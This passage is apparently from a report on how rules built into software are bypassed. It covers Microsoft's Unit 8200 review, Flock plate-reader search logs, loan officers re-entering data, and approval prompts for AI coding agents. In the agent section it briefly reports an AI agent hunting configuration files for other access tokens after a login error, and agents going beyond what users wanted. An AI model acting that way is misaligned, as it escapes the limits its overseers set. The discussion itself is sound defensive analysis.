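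Microsoft (2025) said in May that an internal review and an outside firm had examined the Israeli military's use of its products and found no evidence that the defence ministry had broken the company's terms. After the Guardian's report, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the reporting and had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit in the ministry.

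The first review missed what the second one found, partly because of what Microsoft could see and what it chose not to look at.

| Information | Microsoft's access |
| --- | --- |
| Its own emails, contracts and accounts | Full access |
| How much storage and AI the ministry used, and where | Visible in business records |
| What the stored files contained | Microsoft did not look, citing its privacy commitments to customers |
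| Software on the military's own servers | No visibility |
| Israeli government clouds run by other companies | No visibility |

Usage records can raise suspicion of a breach but can't prove much. Microsoft's internal data linked several Azure subscriptions to Unit 8200, according to an Associated Press story in Value the Markets' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products*. By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, according to the Guardian, as cited in Berger (2025), *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*, but drone footage could have taken up the same space. Only someone who knew the files' contents could tell whether they broke the terms, and Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its promises to customers.

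Microsoft ran the servers and could stop the service, unlike Anthropic on the Pentagon's classified networks. But like Anthropic, it couldn't audit what the customer was doing, so it had to learn from journalists when to use its right to override.

Microsoft also used that right late. The unit appears to have moved the recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the article, about seven weeks before Microsoft announced the suspension. Sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Berger cites Israeli officials who said they had backed up the data and that the suspension did no operational damage. The officials had an interest in saying so, but their claim is plausible, because a customer with a copy of its data and another supplier doesn't lose much.

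Whether this was strictly a bypass is less certain. The Guardian reported that Microsoft and the unit had planned together to move sensitive intelligence material to Azure, after a 2021 meeting between the unit's commander and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Microsoft says that Nadella was not told what kind of data the unit would store. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) cites a report in the Israeli newspaper Globes that the company later investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open enough with headquarters. If local managers knew and raised no objection, the unit might have believed it had permission. The subsidiary's head left in 2026, and the final report doesn't mention it.

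Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* announced stricter reviews before the company signs national security contracts, closer control of employees' security clearances in some countries, periodic policy reviews, more guidance for staff and an anonymous channel for their concerns. These measures may bring warnings earlier, but none of them lets Microsoft or an independent inspector check what a customer has stored.

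Cloud providers have a good reason not to read customers' files, because hospitals and newspapers also rent storage and want their files kept private. Berger thinks outside checks on intelligence agencies are necessary, but asks how well placed technology companies are to provide them, and warns that agencies may avoid suppliers that can cut them off. A single case revealed by leaks is also not enough to estimate how many other customers break the terms.

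### Why people break rules they know

Work pressure is the best-documented reason operators bypass policy. Gillespie and colleagues found a correlation of 0.31 between strain at work and complacent use of AI, a category that includes both breaking policies and careless use. Strain therefore accounts statistically for about a tenth of the variation in complacent use (0.31² ≈ 0.10), and misusing AI may itself add to people's strain. TechIntelPro's *Shadow AI Risks Rise* (2026) reports another survey, in which 60% of employees would accept security risks from unapproved tools to work faster or meet deadlines. The Medical Council of NSW also mentions emergency doctors under pressure to see more patients.

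Targets probably matter too. A detective under orders to close more cases has a reason to skip the alibi check, but none of these studies compares departments with and without such orders. Berg's study of loan officers is better evidence on that question, because the way the bank paid them gave them a reason to re-enter data.

Unclear rules explain some of the policy violations in the office surveys. Fortune (2026) reports that 34% of workers didn't know which AI tools their employer had approved. But confusion doesn't seem to be the main cause, because training should reduce it, and the Melbourne study found more inappropriate or complacent use among employees with AI training (63%) than among those without (46%), even after allowing for how often they used AI. Higher earners were also more likely to break AI policies. The study suggests that both groups may feel their knowledge or seniority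 entitles them to decide for themselves. In the PagerDuty survey, 72% of professionals thought they understood AI for their job better than the team in charge of it, and 81% believed that different rules applied to leaders.

The chance of being caught matters as well. In the simplest model of deterrence, a bypass pays when

b > p × c

where b is the benefit of one bypass, p is the probability that somebody detects it, and c is the cost of the penalty. Suppose a shortcut saves an employee half an hour and a formal warning would be as bad for her as losing 20 hours. The shortcut pays whenever the chance of detection is below 2.5%. Doubling the penalty only lowers that figure to 1.25%, which does nothing if nobody is looking.

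Few people do this calculation, but it helps to explain why threats alone may fail. Fortune reports that 78% of executives wanted to discipline staff for using unapproved AI, while only 21% of workers said anyone had ever warned them about AI policy. In the PagerDuty survey, however, 48% of employees who had used AI outside company policy had faced formal consequences such as warnings. If that figure is right, detection at large companies is fairly common and many people take the risk anyway. Janke doesn't report whether the disciplined employees stopped afterwards.

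Detecting policy violations by police and by Unit 8200 depended mostly on outsiders. A defendant can't challenge a match he never hears about, and Microsoft wasn't reading its customer's files.

### When the rule may be wrong

Some bypasses serve the organisation's own purpose, so an employer that punishes every bypass may be enforcing a bad rule. *Workarounds to Computer Access*, a paper on healthcare, quotes a medical informatics officer who complained that routine password expiry "forces everyone to write down their password". It also describes how expiry can hinder a doctor who visits a hospital only once a month. If such a doctor borrows a login to treat a patient, the hospital should probably change the expiry rule before disciplining the doctor.

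There is similar evidence from offices. In a survey reported by the Journal of Accountancy, 52% of employees said their employer provided approved AI tools, but only 33% said the tools fully met their needs. Among staff who shared possibly sensitive information with unapproved tools, 57% said their direct managers knew they used the tools and supported it. In Fortune's report, 62% of the executives privately thought the risk of unapproved AI was overstated compared with that of not using AI at all. A rule is hardly in force if managers help their staff to break it, but a manager's tacit approval counts as an authorised exception only if the manager has the right to grant one.

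Still, frequent bypassing shows only that a rule is inconvenient. A ban on pasting customers' details into a public chatbot slows employees down but protects customers who will never know about it. Corroboration likewise slows a detective down and protects people he has never met. People who bypass a rule are poor judges of its worth when someone else bears the risk. If an operator at the benefits agency thought that asking a colleague about the threshold was a waste of time, claimants would have little reason to trust that view.

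Secrecy weakens the argument further. If employees hide a useful shortcut, the organisation can't learn from it, and the bad rule stays in place for everyone else. In the PagerDuty survey, 39% of professionals would rather use AI without telling anyone than risk being told it wasn't allowed.

The agency could ask operators who make a change without the required agreement from a colleague to report it the same day and give a reason. It could also promise not to discipline anyone for a first report. Someone other than the head of investigations would then decide whether to keep the rule, change it or enforce it through the system's permissions. Forty reports a year of "nobody else was in the office" would suggest that the agency needs a stand-in approver. Operators would find it much harder to defend an unreported change that the auditor found in the log.

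## Rules built into the interface and where they fall short

An organisation whose staff ignore a written rule can build the rule into its software. The easiest place to put it is usually the interface, meaning the screen, form, prompt or programming interface through which people and other software use the system. For example, the benefits agency could require an operator to type the name of a colleague who agreed to a new threshold before saving it, but an operator in a hurry could type any name.

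### Where software can enforce a rule

Software can enforce rules at several levels. The first three rows of the table use the agency's permitted threshold range of 0.60 to 0.90.

| Place | How the rule works | Whom it stops | Who can get past it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screen | The slider on the operator's page ends at 0.60 and 0.90 | Operators who make a slip or use the page as intended | Anyone who sends the change with a script instead of the page |
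| Server | The program that stores the threshold refuses any number outside the range | People with scripts, and AI agents | Anyone who can edit the database directly or change the range |
| Credentials and data | Only the server's account has the password to the database | Operators and agents who try to go around the server | Whoever holds the password |
| Model weights | Training teaches a language model to refuse certain requests | Users of any copy of the model, even offline | Users who find a wording that works, and anyone who can retrain the copy |
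| Hardware | The machine runs only software with an approved signature | Anyone who tries to load an unapproved version on that machine | Anyone who can run the software on a different machine |

Rules enforced deeper in the system are generally harder to get around, but depth doesn't help when a rule depends on the user's honesty. A server can reliably check what it observes directly, such as which account sent a request and how many requests that account has sent today. If a rule depends on why somebody wants a record, the server can only check that they gave a reason.

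### The reason field in Flock's searches

Flock Safety sells automated licence-plate readers to police departments. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), from the University of Washington Center for Human Rights, explains that the cameras photograph every passing car and AI software turns each picture into searchable text. Officers can search by plate or by a description, such as a colour and a bumper sticker. Departments can share data across a state or the whole country, so one search may cover thousands of camera networks. Flock had more than 120,000 readers by August 2026, according to the ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* (2026).

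Officers have to give a reason for each license plate search. In a lawsuit against Norfolk, Virginia, the Institute for Justice, a public interest law firm, found that the three most common reasons, "cj", "stolen" and "inv", made up nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" and nobody noticed, according to the institute's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026). The EFF, a digital rights group, found that more than 80 agencies had used derogatory or stereotyping terms for Romani people as search reasons, often without mentioning any suspected crime.

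Most officers who typed a reason as vague as "stolen" were probably looking for stolen cars, but an auditor can't tell their searches from the others. Even after a search is discovered, it can be hard to judge. A detective in Milton lost his job after searching for his wife's plate seven times, and his lawyer says there was a medical emergency. *Seven Searches in Milton* (2026), published by DeFlock The USA, a site that campaigns against the cameras, points out that the system had no way to tell an emergency from misuse.

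Some officers did type their real reason, and these entries were the most useful to outsiders. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media used entries such as "ICE" and "illegal immigration" to show that local police were running searches on behalf of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). That month it also reported that a Texas officer had searched camera networks nationwide for a woman who had ended her own pregnancy, giving the reason "had an abortion, search for female".

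### The keyword filter and the offence menu

Flock responded with a filter that returns no data for searches containing blocked keywords. In a letter to Californian police, Flock Safety (2026) says it applied the filter across the state in July 2025 to block searches involving immigration or reproductive healthcare. Marlow, who wrote the ACLU's analysis, reports that officers quickly learned to type "investigation", or even "hehehe", and the software accepted it.

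The filter probably stops officers who don't know the law in the state whose cameras they are searching. But it gives officers who do know the law a reason to lie, and a false entry removes the kind of evidence that exposed the immigration and abortion searches. According to *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* (van Pelt, 2025), Flock also doesn't log the searches it flags as problematic. An officer could therefore try a forbidden search, change the wording and leave only the second attempt in the log.

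In December 2025 Flock added a menu of offence types. Thomas (2025), in *Offense Type Dropdown*, presents it as a way to get clearer records and more consistent audits without slowing officers down. Officers must choose at least one offence before searching. The old reason field becomes optional unless the department requires it, but anyone who chooses "Other" must still type a reason. Administrators can decide which offences appear, except where the law requires the full list.

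With the menu, officers can no longer give "la la la la" as their only explanation. An auditor can also count searches by offence, so she could ask why a town with one murder had 3,000 searches for "homicide". Marlow objects that the menu merely gives officers a list of acceptable purposes, whether or not the one they choose is true. It also makes it easier for them to avoid writing anything revealing. 404 Media's *Police Told to Be ‘as Vague as Permissible’* reports that a Houston-area police intelligence centre had already warned officers to keep their reasons vague because the logs could become public.

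### The statewide setting in Mountain View

A rule about which agencies may search a city's cameras should be stronger than a rule about purposes, because the server has a record of which agency each account belongs to. Mountain View, California, had approved about 75 agencies, on condition that they accepted the city's policies. More than 250 agencies it had not approved also searched its data, about 600,000 times between December 2024 and December 2025, according to Mountain View Voice's *Amid immigration crackdown, Mountain View discovers unauthorized access to license plate data* (2026). A "statewide lookup" setting had given access to any California agency that used the feature. Many of these searches were probably statewide searches that happened to include Mountain View.

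The City of Mountain View's *City statement on Flock Safety Automated License Plate Reader System* (2026) says the statewide function let Flock open 29 of the 30 cameras to agencies the police had not approved. It also says Flock turned on a nationwide setting for the first camera from August to November 2024, without the department's permission or knowledge. According to the statement, several federal agencies searched that camera's data. The city calls this "a system failure on Flock Safety's part".

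In a letter sent to Californian police days later, Flock says that customers decide whom to share with and can always see their settings and each instance of sharing. Flock acknowledges that out-of-state sharing occurred in some Californian communities and that clearer guidance and stronger safeguards would have helped. It disabled the national feature for all Californian agencies in March 2025 and says that not even Flock can now turn on sharing with agencies outside the state. When the police chief switched off the cameras in February 2026, a Flock spokesperson did not address whether unauthorised access had occurred, according to KTVU's *Mountain View turns off license plate readers because of 'unauthorized' federal use*.

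If Flock changed the settings on its own, the city never really controlled who had access. But if the settings were visible, the police could have noticed the statewide setting at any time in the 17 months before they turned it off. The police chief said his department's regular audits had focused on its own officers' searches. Asked why nobody caught the problem sooner, he said, "I couldn't tell you." A record of which account changed each setting would settle much of the dispute.

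The permission check seems to have worked, since the server let in agencies that the settings allowed. The failure was in who controlled the settings. The Berkeley Police Accountability Board's *Police Accountability Board Recommendations to Council* (2026) identifies a clause in Flock's proposed contract with Berkeley that lets the company upgrade its platform without the customer's consent. The board believes such a clause made the silent changes in Mountain View possible, and wants to require Flock to get Berkeley's written consent before changing anything that affects access. Mountain View's council voted unanimously to end its contract with Flock.

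The University of Washington researchers found that the US Border Patrol had searched the data of at least ten police departments in Washington state without their explicit authorisation. They couldn't establish whether Flock had given the agency access or the departments had opted in by ticking a single box. In Dunwoody, Georgia, several Flock employees held "Owner" accounts on the local network. According to van Pelt's website, HaveIBeenFlocked, these accounts gave them full control over the network's searches, cameras and users. A supplier may need access to fix faults, but the customer should be able to grant it for one job and then revoke it.

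### What the logs showed and what Flock removed

Flock gives each department two logs. One lists searches by the department's own officers, and the other, the network audit, lists searches of its cameras by outside agencies. In 2025 both showed the officer, the plate and the stated reason, but not what the search had found. Some departments never checked the logs. When the University of Washington researchers requested them from Sedro-Woolley, the city replied that it had never run either report and so had no records to release.

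In December 2025 Flock removed the officer's name, the plate, the vehicle's description and any free-text reason from the network audits. Flock said this was to protect officers and active investigations. The risk was real, because several departments had published their logs without redacting the plates. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* reports that this revealed details of millions of surveillance targets and many active investigations. Van Pelt had collected the logs into a public search tool covering more than 2.3 million plates.

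Van Pelt points out that Flock's chief executive had promised six months earlier that every search and its reason would stay permanently in the audit trail of every agency whose cameras it covered. Flock could have hidden the names and plates from the public while leaving them in the copies police auditors use. A department that finds a suspicious outside search has to give the entry's ID to the other agency and ask who ran the search, so the searcher's colleagues control the answer. The ID may also be unreliable. HaveIBeenFlocked's *The More the Logs Change, the More the Oversight Stays the Same* reports that a reader who compared successive downloads of public logs found unexplained changes in the entries.

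Despite these weaknesses, logs have led to consequences for misuse. The Institute for Justice lists 197 incidents of misuse or error involving plate readers, generally counting each officer separately. Audits uncovered many of these incidents. A Texas grand jury indicted a Lufkin officer on 100 felony counts. He is accused of running more than 10,000 searches to follow a former girlfriend and her acquaintances. In Savannah, Georgia, the police fired six employees and said Flock's audit function had alerted the department.

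Other cases went on for years. A deputy in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, searched for his former fiancée's plate thousands of times, and the sheriff's office fired him only after a reporter asked about the searches. Counting each officer's searches per plate would have revealed this pattern without anyone judging the stated reasons.

### The controls Flock announced in August 2026

Rankin and Lauer (2026), in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*, describe a further set of controls, many of which become mandatory by 1 January 2027:

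- An officer must link each search to a case by entering a code from the department's records system. Flock's software flags emergency overrides for review.
- An audit tool looks for abnormal search behaviour and locks the officer out until the department has reviewed it.
- Each department can choose the offences for which outside agencies may search its data.
- The standard period for keeping camera data falls from 30 days to seven, but data tied to a case number can stay longer.

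An auditor can check a case code more easily than an entry like "inv", because she can open the case file and see whether the plate is connected to the case. But an officer can still enter the code of a real but unrelated case. An officer can also select a false offence, such as "stolen vehicle" for an immigration search.

The audit tool relies on what officers do rather than what they say, so it should be harder to fool. It would probably catch 10,000 searches for the same few people, but might miss seven searches. As evidence that the tool works, Flock points out that departments identified more misuse after it arrived. Marlow replies that without knowing how many officers misuse the system, nobody can tell whether the tool catches 95% of them or 5%. He wants an independent evaluation. An evaluator could stage a few hundred improper searches and count how many the tool flags.

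Deleting data sooner is the strongest of the four changes because someone who enters a false reason for a search still can't find out where a car was three weeks ago if the record is gone. The exception for case numbers may weaken this change. Marlow warns that if entering a case number preserves everything the search covered, the change could increase the amount of data stored.

Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice calls the announcement "window dressing", because police officers still decide for themselves whom to search. He thinks they should need a warrant from a judge, a second person with no stake in the investigation. Chuck Wexler, who runs a policing think tank, accepts that communities have a legitimate interest in how police use the data, but expects department policy to strike a better balance than changes by the company would.

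### Loan officers who typed the numbers again

An officer's stated reason usually has no effect on what a Flock search returns. False inputs matter more when they determine the decision itself, as at the major European bank studied in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013). The paper uses data on 242,011 consumer loan applications from between May 2008 and June 2010.

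A loan officer entered each applicant's details, and the software calculated a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst). It automatically rejected any application rated worse than a cut-off. The officer couldn't override the rejection but could change the details and request another rating. Officers ran 442,255 scoring trials, an average of 1.83 per application. Their bonus, worth up to 25% of salary, depended on the volume and terms of their loans, not on whether customers repaid them.

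On 4 May 2009, when the cut-off was 11, one officer handled an application for €4,000 like this:

| Trial | Customer's existing debts, as entered | Rating | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | €23,000 | 12 | The software rejected the loan |
| 2 | €10,000 | 11 | The loan passed, but the officer rejected it by hand |
| 3 | €19,000 | Worse than 11 | The loan failed again |
| 4 | €10,000 | Within the cut-off | The officer booked the loan |

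In the second trial, the officer also raised the customer's monthly income from €1,900 to €1,950. Berg and colleagues think the final debt figure was clearly not a correction, because the officer had entered €19,000 and then went back to €10,000 when the loan failed.

The bank's official systems kept only the last trial, so an auditor who opened this file would have found an ordinary loan to a customer with €10,000 of debt. A single risk-management system stored the earlier trials, but loan officers generally didn't know about it and the risk managers had rarely used it. The bank checked a random sample of the supporting documents afterwards but didn't check each loan before granting it.

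Extra trials were most common just past the cut-off, which was originally 14. Applications that first scored 14 averaged 2.09 trials, while those that first scored 15 averaged 3.23. In January 2009 the bank lowered the cut-off to 11 because it was worried about the economy, but left the officers' targets unchanged. The jump then appeared at the new cut-off, with an average of 1.93 trials for applications that first scored 11 and 2.76 for those that first scored 12.

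Some officers must have been correcting honest mistakes, so the researchers looked at how many loans defaulted within 12 months. Honest corrections should make the data more accurate and should not be systematically linked to defaults.

| Loans | Defaults after one or two trials | Defaults after more than two trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All, before January 2009 | 2.16% | 3.33% |
| All, from January 2009 | 2.28% | 3.67% |
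| Final rating of 14, before January 2009 | 7.09% | 12.15% |
| Final rating of 11, from January 2009 | 7.83% | 10.11% |

Among loans with the same final rating, the difference was significant only at the cut-off, where an extra trial could turn a rejection into an acceptance. Defaults were also more common when the trials came in quick succession and when officers had lowered the figures for the customer's debts or expenses. Debts and expenses are easier to falsify than income, because an officer only has to leave something out, whereas extra income needs a document. The evidence is observational, but this pattern is hard to explain as officers honestly correcting mistakes.

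The published version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), found that manipulation was widespread among loan officers and that the incentives behind it reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

The ban on overrides therefore left much of the officers' discretion in place and made it harder to see. A logged override would have recorded which officer disagreed with the software and why. The study doesn't test whether permitting overrides would have reduced the manipulation, and officers paid by volume might have used both methods. At the least, a bank that forbids overrides needs to keep a record of every trial and review applications that passed only after several attempts.

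### Approving an AI agent's actions out of habit

An approval prompt requires only a click from the user. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, traditionally asked the user for approval before running a command or changing a file, and Amazon's Kiro does much the same by default. The software enforces this permission by holding the command until the user answers. Simply instructing the model to seek approval doesn't enforce anything, because the software will still carry out the action if the model fails to follow the instruction.

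Even a real check depends on the person's attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either switched them off or told the software not to ask again about shell commands. People seem to become less cautious with experience. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites Anthropic research in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by their 750th session.

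Most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve most of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To find out whether people were paying attention, Anthropic had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. At one point in each session, the text of a prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

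Anthropic gave the same commands to a classifier, a separate model that labels actions as safe or unsafe, and it blocked 937 of them. The testers caught six that the classifier missed, so having both review every command would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943, a very small gain for the attention of 1,053 people.

Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most of its prompts with the classifier, so it had an interest in a favourable comparison. The testers were also working on somebody else's code in a test environment, and people probably take more care when their own work is at risk. In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. Anthropic still recommends that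 people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Habitual approval also makes the log misleading, because it records that a named person approved the command even if they never read it. Whoever designed the job may be mainly at fault, as with the overloaded reviewer of fraud flags.

One remedy is to ask users less often and about larger decisions. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks. A plan gives the user something to think about and comes before the work instead of interrupting it.

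### Failures that deeper enforcement repairs

Checks on a server stop anyone who tries to bypass the interface, including an AI agent that ignores its instructions. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) describes a check that sits between AI agents and their tools. An agent submits a structured request, and fixed rules outside the model allow it, refuse it or send it to a person. A prohibition always overrides a permission, and any action that no rule covers goes to a person. Some actions also require a particular kind of evidence, so an agent can't make up for a missing change approval by attaching other documents.

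In tests on 60,000 artificial cases, the system never allowed an action that it should have stopped or sent for review. On a further 150 cases based on EU and Austrian rules, two human judges agreed with each other every time. The rule-based systems were more cautious than the judges, and an ordinary language model came closer to the judges' decisions. Fixed rules are therefore less likely to allow an action that should be stopped or reviewed, but they send people more requests, and a reviewer with too many requests may start approving them out of habit.

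A server can also reduce false inputs by taking its data from sources the user can't change. At the European bank, officers ran fewer trials for existing customers. Berg and colleagues say this is because those customers' ratings relied much more on records that officers couldn't edit, such as account activity. The bank could also have required a document before lowering a customer's recorded debts.

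Short-lived credentials limit the damage when the wrong person or system gets access, or when access outlasts its purpose. Anthropic describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. The agent could not have used a token that had expired an hour after its last legitimate use.

When approvals expire, people also have to reconsider old decisions. Mountain View had allowed the police in El Cajon to search its data, which they did about 7,000 times. California's attorney general was suing El Cajon for allegedly sharing plate data with more than 100 agencies in other states, but Mountain View withdrew El Cajon's access only after the Voice asked about it. If each approval had lasted three months, somebody would have had to decide whether to renew El Cajon's.

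A log held by somebody else is protected from the people it describes. The separate copy of the bank's scoring trials is the only reason anyone knows about the €4,000 loan. A police department that had downloaded its network audit every night would still have the officers' names from before December 2025. Hash-chaining the copies would reveal later edits, but a copy can't contain information that the vendor has stopped supplying.

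### Failures that remain

A system can't catch a false input if it has no way to look up the truth. A bank can check a debt with another lender, but no database shows why a detective wanted to find his wife. In cases like the detective's, the system can only require a reason specific enough for an auditor to check later.

Access rights cannot detect collusion, because they determine only whether a person may take an action. In Hall County, Georgia, a deputy who had no access to Flock asked a colleague to look up people she knew. He ran ten searches for her, and both later resigned. The server had applied its access rules correctly to both of them. The University of Washington researchers use the term "side door" access for a larger version of this, in which local police run searches for a federal agency that has no access of its own. Opposed incentives can make collusion less likely, as between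 Berg's loan officers and risk managers.

Administrators remain a problem because somebody has to set the permissions. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues assume that the source of identities, the cryptographic keys and the store of rules are all secure, and their tests don't cover an attacker who controls them. An organisation can require two people to approve any change to permissions, but then somebody administers that requirement. More layers make abuse harder, but there is always a last administrator. Notifying someone outside the organisation of every change helps more, because the last administrator then can't act in secret, even though they can still act alone. Mountain View's police would have learned of the statewide setting on the first day if they had been notified automatically.

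Almost none of the controls described so far work once someone has downloaded a model's weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, log them and cut off a user. But someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the filters or the system prompt, and can often retrain it until it stops refusing requests. The copy runs without credentials, so access to it can't expire. Hardware can keep weights encrypted except on approved machines, but this works only if no unencrypted copy has already left those machines.

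The same applies to a small model like the benefits agency's. An engineer who took a copy home could, as the loan officers did, try different answers until an application scored below 0.80, then give those answers to a friend who was about to apply. The agency's log would contain the friend's low-scoring application but none of the engineer's trials.
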